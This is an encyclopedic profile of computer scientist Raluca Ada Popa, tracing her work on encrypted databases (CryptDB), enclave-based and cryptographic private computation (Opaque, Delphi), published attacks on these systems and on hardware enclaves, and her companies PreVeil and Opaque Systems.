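# Raluca Ada Popa: a career from encrypted databases to AI security at Google DeepMind

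## MIT and CryptDB: querying a database that stays encrypted

Raluca Ada Popa is a Romanian computer scientist who works on security and applied cryptography. She is known for systems that run queries or programs on encrypted data, using a server that never holds the data in readable form. She earned her degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich, and joined the faculty of the University of California, Berkeley in 2015. She co-founded the security companies PreVeil and Opaque Systems and received the 2021 Grace Murray Hopper Award. In 2025 she became a research scientist at Google DeepMind, where she works on AI security.

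### Why encryption and computation conflict

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or in transit, but not while a server is using it. Good encryption makes every value look random, so a database cannot sort the encrypted values, and arithmetic on them produces only more "gibberish", as Popa put it in a 2022 interview with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Operators therefore usually give the server the key, and anyone who takes over the server gets the key too.

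A threat model is the set of assumptions designers make about what an attacker can see and do. Here the attacker controls the server and could be a curious administrator or an intruder who can read its disk and memory. Researchers have several ways to let a server work under that threat. Homomorphic encryption allows some calculations directly on encrypted values. Fully homomorphic schemes allow any calculation, but Popa's doctoral adviser, Nickolai Zeldovich, put their slowdown at a factor of a billion, according to Electronic Design's *Onions of encryption boost big-data security*. Property-preserving encryption deliberately leaves one property of the data visible, such as equality or order, so that a database can use it. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. A hardware enclave is a protected area of a processor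 whose contents the machine's owner and operating system cannot read, so the data can be decrypted only there.

### The MIT years

Popa earned two bachelor's degrees from MIT in 2009, in computer science and mathematics. She earned a master's degree in 2010, and her thesis won MIT's Johnson award for the best computer science thesis, according to Ericsson's *Raluca Ada Popa*. She continued to combine the two subjects, telling ACM that she had tried research areas with only real systems or only deep mathematics and had missed the other each time.

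Popa completed her doctorate under Zeldovich in 2014. Her thesis, *Building practical systems that compute on encrypted data*, starts from the premise that companies try to keep intruders out of their servers and often fail. It covers CryptDB, a database system, and Mylar, a related system for web applications. A medical application at Newton-Wellesley Hospital near Boston was already using Mylar. The thesis won the George Sprowls award for doctoral theses in MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, according to HPCwire's *Opaque Systems Founder Receives ACM Grace Murray Hopper Award*. After her doctorate, Popa spent time at ETH Zurich before going to Berkeley.

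### How CryptDB works

CryptDB dates from the middle of Popa's doctorate. She and her coauthors Redfield, Zeldovich and Hari Balakrishnan presented it at the Symposium on Operating Systems Principles in October 2011. They observed that nearly all queries in SQL, the standard database query language, consist of a few basic operations: testing whether two values are equal, comparing their order, adding them up, matching rows across tables and searching for words. A database can therefore use a separate, fast encryption scheme for each operation instead of one slow scheme that supports every function.

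The application sends its queries as before. A proxy program on a trusted machine holds the master key and intercepts them. It replaces the names of tables and columns with meaningless labels, encrypts the constants in the query, passes the query on and decrypts the answer. The database server runs unmodified MySQL or Postgres with some added functions. The main threat model assumes a passive attacker at that server, who reads everything but changes nothing. Popa and colleagues thought this realistic because reading data leaves few traces, while altering it is likely to be noticed.

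| Type of encryption | What the server can do | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized | Store and return values | Approximate size |
| Deterministic | Test equality, group, count | Which rows hold the same value |
| Order-preserving | Select ranges, sort, find the largest | The order of the values, and repeats |
| Homomorphic (Paillier) | Add | Approximate size |
| Keyword search | Find whole words | Number of words, and which rows match a search |

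The proxy stores several copies of each value, each wrapped in layers of encryption called an onion. One onion has randomized encryption over deterministic encryption, and another has randomized encryption over order-preserving encryption. Numbers also get an onion for addition, and text gets one for search. Every column starts with its strongest layer in place, and the proxy removes a layer only when a query requires it. The proxy derives a different key from the master key for each combination of table, column, onion and layer, so handing over one key opens only one layer of one column.

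Take a company with four employees. The figures and the shortened ciphertexts (encrypted values) below are invented for illustration.

| Name | Salary | Order onion before the query | Order onion after the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 52,000 | x91c4 | 3907 |
| Ben | 61,000 | x07ae | 4655 |
| Chloe | 61,000 | xd35b | 4655 |
| David | 75,000 | x6f20 | 5820 |

The application asks for everyone who earns more than 60,000:

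`SELECT Name FROM Employees WHERE Salary > 60000`

According to the proxy's records, the salary column still has its randomized layer, under which Ben's and Chloe's equal salaries look different. A comparison needs the order-preserving layer. The proxy therefore sends the server the key to the outer layer, with a command to strip that layer from the whole column. It then encrypts 60,000 under the order-preserving key, which gives 4410 in this example, and sends the rewritten query:

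`SELECT C1-Eq, C1-IV FROM Table1 WHERE C2-Ord > 4410`

C1 stands for the name column and C2 for the salary column. The "IV" is a random number the proxy needs for decryption. The server compares numbers as any database would and returns three encrypted names. The proxy decrypts them and passes Ben, Chloe and David to the application.

Someone watching the server can now rank all four salaries, including Ana's, which the query did not return, and can tell that two are the same. The names remain under randomized encryption, but the salary column stays at the lower layer. This keeps the system fast, because later range queries need no further decryption, but the exposure lasts. Popa and colleagues suggested restoring the outer layer after rare queries as a possible extension. They also let the proxy sort the decrypted rows when the application wants a full list ordered by salary, so the server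 never needs the order.

A request for the average salary uses the addition onion. Under Paillier encryption, multiplying two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum: Enc(x) · Enc(y) = Enc(x + y). The server multiplies the four stored values and returns one ciphertext, which the proxy decrypts to 249,000 and divides by four. Addition and comparison have to stay in separate onions. If both worked on the same ciphertext, an attacker could add one to Ana's encrypted salary until it matched Ben's and, by counting the additions, learn that the salaries differ by 9,000. Because of this separation, CryptDB cannot evaluate a condition such as `salary > age*2+10` in one pass on the server.

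Joins, which match rows from two tables, required new cryptography. Each column has its own key, so equal values in different columns look unrelated. Popa and colleagues compute a tag for each value v as P^(K·F(v)), where P is a public point on an elliptic curve, F is a keyed pseudorandom function common to all columns, and K is the column's own key. The proxy permits a join between columns with keys K and K′ by sending the server K/K′. The server raises the second column's tags to that power, which turns P^(K′·F(v)) into P^(K·F(v)), so equal values match without anyone decrypting them. A server that can join column A with B and B with C can also join A with C.

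All this assumes that the proxy is safe. A second threat model covers an intruder who takes over the application server and the proxy too. CryptDB limits the damage by tying the encryption keys to users' passwords, so the intruder can read the data of people who are logged in during the break-in but not anyone else's. Developers have to annotate the database to say who may read what. Three web applications each needed 11 to 13 distinct annotations and changes to between two and seven lines of code.

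### Speed and coverage

CryptDB reduced the throughput of phpBB, a web forum program, by 14.5% compared with plain MySQL. Putting an off-the-shelf proxy in front of MySQL, with no encryption, reduced it by 8.3%, more than half of that loss. The researchers encrypted only the 23 phpBB columns they judged sensitive, out of 563. On TPC-C, a standard database workload, they encrypted all 92 columns, and throughput fell by 21% to 26%, depending on the number of processor cores. Sums slowed the most, to half their normal throughput.

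The TPC-C figure somewhat understates the system's overhead. It measures only the database server, while the proxy ran on a separate machine with 48 cores. The researchers had also set the encryption layers in advance, so none had to be stripped during the test. The proxy added 0.6 milliseconds to an average query, which took the server 0.12 milliseconds, and the encrypted database took up 3.76 times as much space as the unencrypted one. This overhead was still far smaller than the billionfold slowdown of fully homomorphic encryption, and small enough to make the approach usable.

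To find out how many real queries CryptDB could handle, Popa and her colleagues analyzed about ten days of traffic on a shared MIT database server, which included 126 million queries touching 128,840 columns. They concluded that CryptDB could support all but 1,094 of the columns, or all but 571 if the proxy did some light processing, which is the source of the often-repeated 99.5% figure. That figure measures how many columns CryptDB could run the queries on, not how well it would protect them. With the proxy's help, about 65% of the columns could keep randomized encryption. About 27% would drop to deterministic encryption and 6.6% to order-preserving encryption, so about a third of the columns would reveal repeated values or their order to anyone with access to the server.

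### The hospital attacks and the authors' reply

Popa and colleagues had acknowledged that the lower layers reveal which values repeat and how they are ordered, but they had not measured how much an attacker could reconstruct from this. Naveed, Kamara and Wright (2015) measured it with hospital records in *Inference Attacks on Property-Preserving Encrypted Databases*. They considered a weaker attacker than the one in the CryptDB paper, someone who steals a single copy of the encrypted database and never sees a query. They assumed that the medical application had been running long enough for CryptDB to have lowered each column to the layer its queries required, and that the attacker had statistics about similar patients.

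The researchers targeted 2009 patient data from the 200 largest hospitals in a national US sample, with 12,975 to 121,664 patients each, and from 200 small ones. The statistics came from the 2004 edition of the same sample, which shared fewer than 4% of its hospitals with the 2009 edition. The researchers tested the deterministic columns a second time using a file that Texas had put online, and the attack did about as well.

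Against deterministic encryption, frequency analysis was enough. The attacker pairs the most common ciphertext with the most common value in the statistics, the second with the second, and so on. Order-preserving columns gave the attacker more to use. If every possible value occurs in the column, sorting the ciphertexts decrypts it outright, without any statistics. For other columns Naveed and colleagues devised a "cumulative attack", which scores each pairing of a ciphertext i with a candidate value j:

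C(i, j) = |ψᵢ − πⱼ|² + |φᵢ − μⱼ|²

Here ψ and π are the frequencies of the value in the stolen column and in the statistics, and φ and μ are the shares of rows at or below it. A ciphertext larger than 90% of its column probably stands for a value larger than about 90% of the public data. A standard algorithm then finds the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total score. For the 200 large hospitals, with the 2004 statistics, the results were these:

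| Attribute | Possible values | Recovered from deterministic encryption | Recovered from order-preserving encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality risk | 4 | All patients at 99% of hospitals | All patients at every hospital |
| Disease severity | 4 | All patients at 51% of hospitals | All patients at every hospital |
| Age | 125 | At least 10% of patients at 84.5% of hospitals | At least 99% of patients at 82.5% of hospitals |
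| Length of stay | 365 | At least 83% of patients at half the hospitals | At least 99.77% of patients at every hospital |

The effect of adding order is clearest in the age row. Many ages are about equally common, so frequency alone barely distinguishes them, but frequency and order together identify nearly all of them.

How well these rates apply to a real hospital depends on which columns its software queries. Naveed and colleagues checked OpenEMR, a medical records program that the CryptDB paper had also used as a test case, and found that it handles six of their twelve attributes in some form, including age, sex and race. For mortality risk, disease severity and length of stay, they assumed queries that seemed reasonable. Some of those queries involved sorting, which CryptDB's proxy can do without exposing the order. The result for age, which is damaging on its own, does not depend on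 such assumptions.

Popa, Zeldovich and Balakrishnan replied in a 2015 report, *Guidelines for Using the CryptDB System Securely*. They argued that the attackers had used the system wrongly. An administrator should mark sensitive columns, which the proxy then keeps under strong encryption. Patients' ages and illnesses are plainly sensitive, they said, so the attacks would not have worked on a properly configured hospital database. The original CryptDB paper partly supports them. It describes a setting that lets developers fix the lowest encryption layer the proxy may expose, and it concedes that CryptDB's security "is not perfect".

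Kamara had heard the same defense from the press, and he rejected it in *Attacking Encrypted Database Systems* (2015), a post on a Brown University site. He argued that once an administrator marks a field as sensitive, the server can no longer query it, so the system can run queries only on encrypted data that nobody needed to hide. His claim that such fields cannot be queried "at all---ever" is slightly overstated. As he acknowledges in his own paper with Naveed and Wright, the trusted side can download a column and search it there. The download would typically be less than half a megabyte for an encrypted column of ages, even at the 200 largest hospitals in their study, which averaged about 24,000 patients each, but downloading whole columns defeats most of CryptDB's purpose.

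The two sides largely agreed on the facts. Allison Linn, who wrote the announcement for Microsoft Research, Kamara's employer at the time, said the weakness arose when the data is "being used in certain ways". They disagreed about which configuration counts as CryptDB, and the attackers had the better case. The 2011 paper presents a system that works on an unannotated database and automatically lowers the encryption as queries arrive. To be safe under the guidelines, an administrator has to override that default and accept that some queries will no longer work. CryptDB's developers were right about most columns, though. Of the 566 OpenEMR columns they had considered for encryption, 526 kept randomized encryption, because the program only stores and fetches them. Another 31 came down to the deterministic or order-preserving layer, and the hospital attacks apply to columns of that kind.

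### Names and birthdates

A defender of CryptDB quoted in *Forbes* had said that order-preserving encryption suits "high-entropy values", meaning values that are hard to guess. Kamara replied that even if patients' ages were spread evenly over 125 possible values, a column would contain every age after roughly n ln n = 604 patients, and sorting would then decrypt it. In his data, 827 of 1,050 hospitals had more patients than that. (The exact expectation is nearer 676, but the difference is too small to matter here.) However, the calculation works only for short ranges. With four billion equally likely values, a column would need about 95 billion rows to contain them all, so people could still hope that order-preserving encryption was safe for data with many possible values.

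Grubbs, Sekniqi and colleagues removed most of that hope in *Leakage-Abuse Attacks against Order-Revealing Encryption*. They attacked customer records encrypted with the order-preserving scheme that CryptDB used, and recovered 99% of first names, 97% of last names and 90% of birthdates, but only 12% of ZIP codes. Always guessing the most common name would have recovered 5% of first names and 1% of last names. Besides order, the scheme's ciphertexts reveal roughly the first half of each value. The software pads short names to the length of the longest, so a short name can lie entirely within the exposed half. This let them recover almost 97% of last names with simple arithmetic and no statistics.

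*An Ideal-Security Protocol for Order-Preserving Encoding*, which Popa published with Li and Zeldovich in 2013, gave the first scheme that reveals nothing about the encrypted values beyond their order. It does this by letting stored ciphertexts change. Grubbs and colleagues still recovered 84% of first names and 38% of last names from schemes of this type, using only order and frequency. They judged the security benefit of the order-preserving schemes in commercial use to be "quite marginal".

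This settles the dispute over the order-preserving layer against CryptDB, at least for personal data, because order itself reveals information that no better implementation can hide. Randomized and homomorphic encryption are unaffected, as is deterministic encryption where no value repeats. Google's experimental Encrypted BigQuery and Microsoft's Always Encrypted, the two best-known products that MIT CSAIL lists as following CryptDB, offered deterministic encryption but not order-preserving encryption. Frequency analysis still works on them where a deterministically encrypted column holds a few values that repeat often, such as sex or race in a hospital's records.

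## Berkeley: shared analysis and machine learning on private data

Popa joined UC Berkeley in July 2015, the year Naveed and colleagues published their attacks on CryptDB. Her group turned to hardware enclaves and secure multi-party computation, two other ways of computing on encrypted data. Biographies from ACM and ACAMS, an association of financial-crime specialists, suggest that the university promoted her to associate professor between January 2021 and September 2022.

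### Two laboratories

Berkeley's computer systems professors share laboratories that close after five or six years so that the group can choose a new problem, Popa explained in BigDATAwire's *People to Watch 2023* (2023). She co-founded and co-directed two of them. RISELab, which opened in January 2017 according to BigDATAwire's *People to Watch 2017* (2017), built open-source software for making real-time decisions on live data with strong security. Its successor, the Sky Computing Lab (SkyLab), works on programs that run across several cloud providers. *The Sky Above The Clouds* (Chasins, Cheung and colleagues, 2022), which has 17 coauthors including Popa, describes the lab's founding idea as cloud computing through an "intercloud broker". A customer gives the broker a job, and the broker chooses which clouds run which parts of it. Popa directs SkyLab's security research.

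She is also among the leaders of a planned AI Systems Lab at Berkeley, as Konwinski (2025) announced in *Hello, world*. His Laude Institute will give the lab, which SiliconANGLE (2025) expected to open in 2027, $3 million a year for five years.

### Opaque: hiding the pattern of access

Apache Spark spreads the analysis of large data sets across many machines, and its Spark SQL component runs database queries. *Opaque* (Zheng, Dave and colleagues, including Popa, 2017) ran Spark SQL inside hardware enclaves. The team's slides list CryptDB's drawback as "limited functionality" and do not mention its leaks. An enclave removes the limit on functionality because it decrypts the data and can run any computation on it.

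The operating system can still see which pages of memory the program touches and which machines exchange messages. According to The Next Platform, earlier researchers had used page accesses alone to extract recognizable outlines of images and hundreds of kilobytes of text from documents in a spellchecker. Another team had used only the source and destination of encrypted network messages to work out the age group, marital status and birthplace in some rows of a census database.

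Zheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with six invented patients, four with diabetes and two with cancer, and a query that counts the patients with each disease:

`SELECT count(*) FROM medical GROUP BY disease`

Spark normally sends all rows with the same disease to the same machine. The rows are encrypted, but an observer might see rows 1, 2, 4 and 6 go to one machine and rows 3 and 5 go to another. Anyone who knows that diabetes is twice as common as cancer can then label the two groups. If the observer also knows that row 3 belongs to a certain patient, they learn that patient's diagnosis. This is the frequency analysis that worked against CryptDB, applied to traffic instead of stored values.

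Opaque's defense is oblivious computation, in which the program makes the same memory and network accesses for every input of the same size. Its basic tool is an oblivious sort. The sort compares records in a fixed sequence of pairs and writes both back each time, whether or not it swapped them, so an observer cannot tell which ones moved.

For the query above, Opaque first sorts the six rows by disease across two machines. This splits the diabetes group, with one row on the first machine and three on the second. Each machine scans its rows and reports a summary. Opaque then sends the second machine the count it is missing, "Diabetes: 1", and sends the first machine a dummy message, so that both receive something. Finally, each machine scans its rows again and writes one record for every row it reads:

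| Machine | Row after sorting | Record written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancer | Dummy |
| 1 | Cancer | Cancer: 2 |
| 1 | Diabetes | Dummy |
| 2 | Diabetes | Dummy |
| 2 | Diabetes | Dummy |
| 2 | Diabetes | Diabetes: 4 |

Opaque uses a second oblivious sort to separate the dummies from the real counts, then discards the dummies. The observer sees two sorts and some scans of six rows, and learns that the query produced two groups but not which patients are in them.

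In Opaque's standard oblivious mode, the cloud provider learns the input and output sizes of each step and the plan Opaque chose for the query. A slower mode hides both by padding the final output to a publicly known maximum. The provider can see the query itself in either mode. The customer's own computer plans the query, because a malicious cloud could plan it wrongly, and the customer can verify that nobody has tampered with the result.

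### What obliviousness costs

Most of the overhead comes from sorting. In Opaque's sort, every machine sorts its data four times, and the machines exchange data over the network between rounds. Zheng and colleagues therefore designed a query planner that avoids sorts where it can. Suppose the query above should count only patients over 30. Without the planner, Opaque marks each row 0 (keep) or 1 (drop), sorts by the mark, cuts off the dropped rows, and then sorts again by disease. The planner combines these into a single sort by both mark and disease, which reduces the query's total from three sorts to two.

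The planner also saves time when some tables hold nothing private. Once a sensitive table enters a query, every later step that uses its data has to be oblivious. For example, a query might find the cheapest medication for each hospital patient, with only the patient table marked as sensitive. A conventional planner would start with the patient table because it is the smallest. Opaque matches diseases with medications first, at normal speed, and adds the patients last. Together, these techniques made queries two to five times faster. Marking a table as sensitive in Opaque only slows queries, whereas in CryptDB it had stopped the server from querying the data.

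With encryption and verification but no obliviousness, Opaque ran between 52% faster and 3.3 times slower than ordinary Spark SQL. Zheng and colleagues put the overhead of obliviousness at 1.6 to 46 times. The low end of that range understates the overhead for database queries. All three queries in their slides, run on a standard benchmark with a million records and five machines, had an overhead of 21 to 45 times. Opaque was still about 2,300 times faster than GraphSC, an earlier oblivious system, at PageRank, which ranks the points in a network by their links.

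Part of the slowdown came from the hardware. Opaque used Intel's SGX enclaves, which had 128 megabytes of protected memory on the test machines, and the processor had to re-encrypt data whenever it left that memory.

MIT Technology Review wrote in 2019 that companies such as IBM were using Opaque. However, the public alpha release on Opaque's GitHub page left out the oblivious mode and the verification of results. Its users got encryption inside an enclave, but not the protection against leaking access patterns that distinguished Opaque from earlier enclave systems.

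### Delphi: predictions on private inputs

Enclaves require trust in the company that makes the chip. *Delphi* (Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2020), on which Popa was the senior author, avoids this by using cryptography alone. Suppose a company owns a neural network and a client wants a prediction about private data, such as a medical scan. Normally the client has to send the scan to the company, or the company has to put its valuable model on the client's device. *Delphi* lets the two compute the prediction together without either showing the other its data.

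A neural network alternates between linear layers, which multiply the input by the model's weights and add up the results, and activation functions, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Delphi uses a different cryptographic method for each, much as CryptDB used different methods for different database operations. It does the slow work before the client's input arrives.

In the preparation phase, the client chooses a random mask r for each linear layer and sends it to the server under homomorphic encryption. The server multiplies the encrypted mask by its weights M, subtracts a random number s of its own, and returns the result. The client decrypts it to get Mr − s. The server never sees the mask, and s hides the weights from the client.

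In the live phase, the client subtracts the mask from its real input x and sends x − r. The server computes M(x − r) + s with ordinary arithmetic, which is fast. The two sides now hold numbers that add up to the layer's true output:

[M(x − r) + s] + [Mr − s] = Mx

An invented example uses a single weight of 3, an input of 5, r = 8 and s = 11. During preparation, the client obtains 3 × 8 − 11 = 13. In the live phase, it sends 5 − 8 = −3, and the server computes 3 × (−3) + 11 = 2. The client's 13 and the server's 2 add up to 15, which is 3 × 5. The real protocol uses arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, so that masked values look random.

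ReLU has to test whether a number is negative, which neither side can do with only its own share. So Delphi uses a garbled circuit, a scrambled version of a small logic circuit that someone else can evaluate once without seeing the values inside. During preparation, the server sends the client the circuit, and the client obtains the keys for its own share of the input. In the live phase, the server sends the keys for its share. The client evaluates the circuit and sends the server the output, which is the activation minus the next layer's mask. The next layer then starts from a masked input, as the first did. After the last layer, the server sends its share of the output, and the client adds it to its own share to get the prediction.

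The client learns the prediction and the network's general structure, such as the number and size of its layers, but not the weights. The company learns neither the input nor the prediction. A client can still learn something about the model by asking for many predictions, as with any prediction service.

Garbled circuits require a lot of computation and communication, so Delphi replaces some of the ReLUs with quadratic functions, which require much less of both on shared values. Too many replacements make the network less accurate, so a planner searches for versions of the network that balance efficiency and accuracy.

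Mishra and colleagues measured predictions 22 times faster than with the best earlier protocol, counting only the time a client waits in the live phase. The two sides must still repeat the preparation for every prediction, because a mask is safe to use only once. The gain therefore matters more for a service with quiet periods in which to prepare than for one that is always busy.

### Related systems

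Delphi assumes that both sides follow the protocol, though they may try to learn what they can from it. MUSE protects the model against a client that breaks the protocol to extract the weights. Helen lets several organizations, such as hospitals, train a linear model on their combined records without showing them to one another. Senate lets organizations run SQL queries on their combined data in a similar way, and stays secure even if all but one of them cheat. DORY lets users search encrypted files without revealing to the servers which files match, if at least one server is honest. MC2 is an open-source project that includes the group's research prototypes and a more mature program for running Spark analyses in enclaves, which Popa told ACM was meant to let non-experts try the technology.

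The overhead of cryptography still limits all the systems that don't use enclaves. In the same 2022 interview, Popa contrasted "purely cryptographic solutions" with enclave systems, many of which she called fast enough for practical use. She predicted that many cloud data systems would move to confidential computing, the commercial name for processing data inside hardware enclaves.

### Attacks on enclaves

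Popa told BigDATAwire in 2023 that confidential computing "is not perfect" and that researchers were still trying to eliminate side channels, which are indirect signs, such as memory accesses, that let an attacker infer data. Her solution was to run oblivious programs inside enclaves on a major cloud with good conventional security, so that an attacker has to defeat two layers of protection.

The attacks of 2025 and 2026 targeted the enclaves themselves. By then the main products were Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines. Intel is phasing out SGX in favor of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. All three depend on attestation, a signed report that proves to a remote customer that the processor is genuine and running the expected software.

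SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* describes TEE.fail, an attack that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed in October 2025. They placed a device costing under $1,000 between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. Like one of CryptDB's weaker layers, the memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys. They also extracted attestation keys, which let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, including for AI programs on Nvidia's chips.

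De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a device that makes memory discard new data. It introduces an error into a write command and suppresses the alarm, so the processor later reads the old data as if it were current. They used this to forge attestation reports on Intel TDX. The attack works because the encryption does not check that data is current. The designers left out that check so that enclaves could handle large workloads. The older SGX processors that Opaque used did have it, which helps explain why their protected memory was so small.

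Intel and AMD replied to TEE.fail that attacks requiring physical access are outside their threat model. This exclusion is reasonable when the attackers are ordinary hackers, who cannot get into a data center. It is less convincing for customers who bought confidential computing to avoid trusting the cloud provider, whose staff have physical access to the machines.

AMD could not give that answer to Fabricked, an attack that needs only software. Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed it in April 2026, according to *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* in Tom's Hardware. When a server starts, AMD's security processor sets up a table that records who may access each page of memory. Malicious startup firmware can reroute the processor's writes to that table so that they disappear, while the system still reports that setup succeeded.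 The cloud operator can then read and change the customer's memory, and the attack works every time. AMD explicitly treats this firmware as untrusted in its threat model, so the attack was in scope. The company issued patches for three generations of processors.

The patches did not prevent further attacks. *Mior* (2026) presents another software attack on the same internal routing. It sends the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, which lets the setup pass its checks while the protections remain off. *SKYFALL* describes a different method, in which privileged software recovers data that a protected virtual machine has left in the processor's cache. It exploits gaps in AMD's fixes for earlier attacks of this type.

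Customers can also connect to the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues tested seven ways of linking attestation to an encrypted connection. None prevented an attack in which a customer verifies a legitimate server but encrypts the data for a malicious one. Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp was among the affected systems.

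Oblivious computation hides only the pattern of access, so it does not stop any of these attacks, which expose or alter the data itself or send it to the wrong place. The second of Popa's two layers therefore fails when the first one does. Delphi and the other purely cryptographic systems are unaffected because they do not depend on enclaves, but they are slower.

### The Hopper Award and other honors

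ACM announced in 2022 that Popa had won the 2021 Grace Murray Hopper Award "for the design of secure distributed systems". The $35,000 award recognizes a contribution that a computer professional made at age 35 or younger. ACM praised systems in which servers process data "without decrypting" it, which describes CryptDB and Delphi better than Opaque, whose enclaves decrypt the data.

Some biographical pages wrongly date the award to 2019, the year MIT Technology Review named her one of its 35 Innovators Under 35. Her other honors include a Sloan Research Fellowship, a Microsoft Faculty Fellowship and a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation.

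## Two companies: PreVeil and Opaque Systems

Around 2015, as she was moving to Berkeley, Popa co-founded PreVeil with Randy Battat and Sanjeev Verma, two telecommunications executives. Battat became chief executive, Verma chairman and Popa chief technology officer. She still held that post when PreVeil (2018) announced her Sloan fellowship and described her as one of the developers of its encrypted email and file sharing.

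### How PreVeil works

PreVeil's server stores and forwards messages and files but, unlike CryptDB's, does not have to sort or compare their contents. PreVeil can therefore use strong encryption throughout, without the weaker layers that exposed CryptDB's columns.

Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data for them, and a private key, which decrypts that data and stays on the user's devices. Suppose Ana sends Ben a contract. Her device creates a new random key, encrypts the contract with it, and then encrypts that key with Ben's public key. The server receives both ciphertexts but can't read either. Ben's device decrypts the random key with his private key, then uses the random key to decrypt the contract. If Ana shares the contract with ten people, her device encrypts the contract once and the short key ten times.

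The key on the device also replaces the password, so an attacker cannot get in by tricking someone into revealing one. But a user who loses every device also loses the key, unless the organization has set up a way to recover it.

Administrators are a harder problem because, in an ordinary email system, a single administrator can reset any account and read everyone's mail, and so can an intruder who takes over that administrator's account. PreVeil lets an organization require several people to approve sensitive actions, such as exporting employees' mail. The standard cryptographic way to enforce such a rule is secret sharing, which splits a key so that only a large enough group can rebuild it.

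Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three administrators should be able to recover it. The software picks a random slope, here 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. The administrators receive the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. The first and third can work out that the line rises by 8 over two steps, so its slope is 4 and it starts at 7. The first administrator alone knows only that the line passes through 11 at x = 1, and a line from any starting value could do that. To require three people, the software uses a parabola instead of a line. Real systems use very long keys and the same wrap-around arithmetic as Delphi.

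PreVeil claimed in 2018 that its design "ensures data is protected even when the server is breached". The claim is fair for the contents of messages and files, but end-to-end encryption has limits. Malicious software on Ben's laptop can read whatever Ben can read. The server also needs an address to deliver each message, so an intruder there can learn who writes to whom. And if Ana's device gets Ben's public key from the server, a malicious server could substitute its own key unless Ana can check the key independently.

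PreVeil's main customers are US defense contractors. Many handle unclassified information that the government restricts, such as technical drawings of parts. The Defense Department began phasing its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification into contracts in November 2025. The certification involves 110 security requirements for most companies with such information. A small manufacturer can give PreVeil to the few employees who handle the drawings and leave everyone else on the existing email system, which costs less than moving the whole company to a government-grade cloud. Encryption meets only some of the requirements, so the manufacturer still has to train its staff, lock its doors and plan for security breaches.

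### From RISELab to Opaque Systems

Opaque Systems came directly out of Popa's research at RISELab, where she and her co-founders, Ion Stoica, Rishabh Poddar, Wenting Zheng and Chester Leung, had worked on the open-source MC2 project. According to Opaque Systems, MC2's success led the founders to start the company. They named it after the Opaque research system, and Zheng was the first author of the paper on that system. The system extended Apache Spark, and Stoica had already co-founded Databricks, the company behind Spark.

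Poddar was the first chief executive. Popa was president from January 2021 to December 2024, according to her LinkedIn profile, as cited in *Un startup co-fondat de românca Raluca Ada Popa și de Ion Stoica* (Tătaru, 2026).

Opaque sold convenience as much as security. In a 2022 interview with VentureBeat, Popa called enclave technology "very raw" because chip makers offered only a low-level interface to it. Opaque's platform set up groups of enclaves, managed the rules for using data and ran analyses, so customers did not need hardware specialists.

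### The case for pooling data

Popa told VentureBeat that confidential computing would let organizations jointly analyze data that they could not show one another. Her main examples were banks looking for fraud and hospitals looking for better diagnoses and treatments. Departments of a single company could use it too.

For example, three banks might each see a customer send $3,000 to the same new account within an hour. Each payment looks normal by itself, but the three together look like fraud. To find such patterns, the banks agree on a program. Each bank then checks an enclave's attestation report to confirm that the enclave is running that program, and sends it the key to the bank's encrypted records. The enclave decrypts the records, compares the payments and returns only the number of the suspicious account. The banks never see one another's customer records, and the cloud provider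 sees only encrypted data.

Popa described this as a new kind of access control. A database usually controls who may read which rows and columns. Confidential computing can instead give someone access only to the result of a calculation, such as a statistic or a trained model, and keep all the underlying records hidden.

However, the result itself can reveal private data. If two banks compute their combined fraud losses and get $100 million, a bank that lost $40 million knows that the other lost $60 million. Encryption can't prevent this, because the bank needs only the shared result and its own figure. Including more banks helps, as does adding random noise to the result. Trained models can also memorize individual records. The participants therefore have to decide carefully which calculations to allow, because the enclave can only enforce their decision.

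A model trained inside an enclave learns the same biases as one trained elsewhere on the same data, because the program in the enclave works on decrypted records. The biases may even be harder to find if nobody is allowed to inspect the data. VentureBeat was therefore mistaken to suggest that training on encrypted data would avoid revealing information that might lead to bias.

### Trusting the chip maker

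Popa said that enclaves were "basically achieving the same effect as the cryptographic mechanisms", but at the speed of an ordinary processor. She called fully homomorphic encryption "orders of magnitude too slow" for analytics and machine learning when it first appeared. She was right about the speed, but the two do not offer the same security. A bank that uses homomorphic encryption can keep the only key, while a bank that uses an enclave gives its key to a processor and has to trust the company that made it.

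That trust means relying on the manufacturer to have designed the processor without serious flaws, to have protected the secret keys inside it, and to vouch only for genuine chips. Someone with attestation keys like those extracted in the TEE.fail attack could trick a bank into sending its key to an unprotected machine. When banks pool their data, one successful attack could expose the records of every bank in the group.

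Banks already trust Intel and AMD to make the processors in their own data centers, but using a cloud enclave requires more trust. A processor in a bank's own building only has to calculate correctly, while an enclave in the cloud also has to keep secrets from the people who own and operate the machine. The amount of trust required also depends on the product. Popa told VentureBeat that Intel's SGX tended to have stronger integrity guarantees, AMD's SEV tended to be faster, and Amazon's Nitro enclaves relied mostly on software.

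Her case is still good where the realistic alternative is not to share data at all. Competing banks have more reason to trust a chip maker than each other, and an enclave protects them against many ordinary intruders. The case is weaker for data that a cloud provider's staff or a government might work hard to get. A protocol such as Senate, which needs no trusted hardware, protects that data better if its users can accept the lower speed.

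### From data analysis to AI agents

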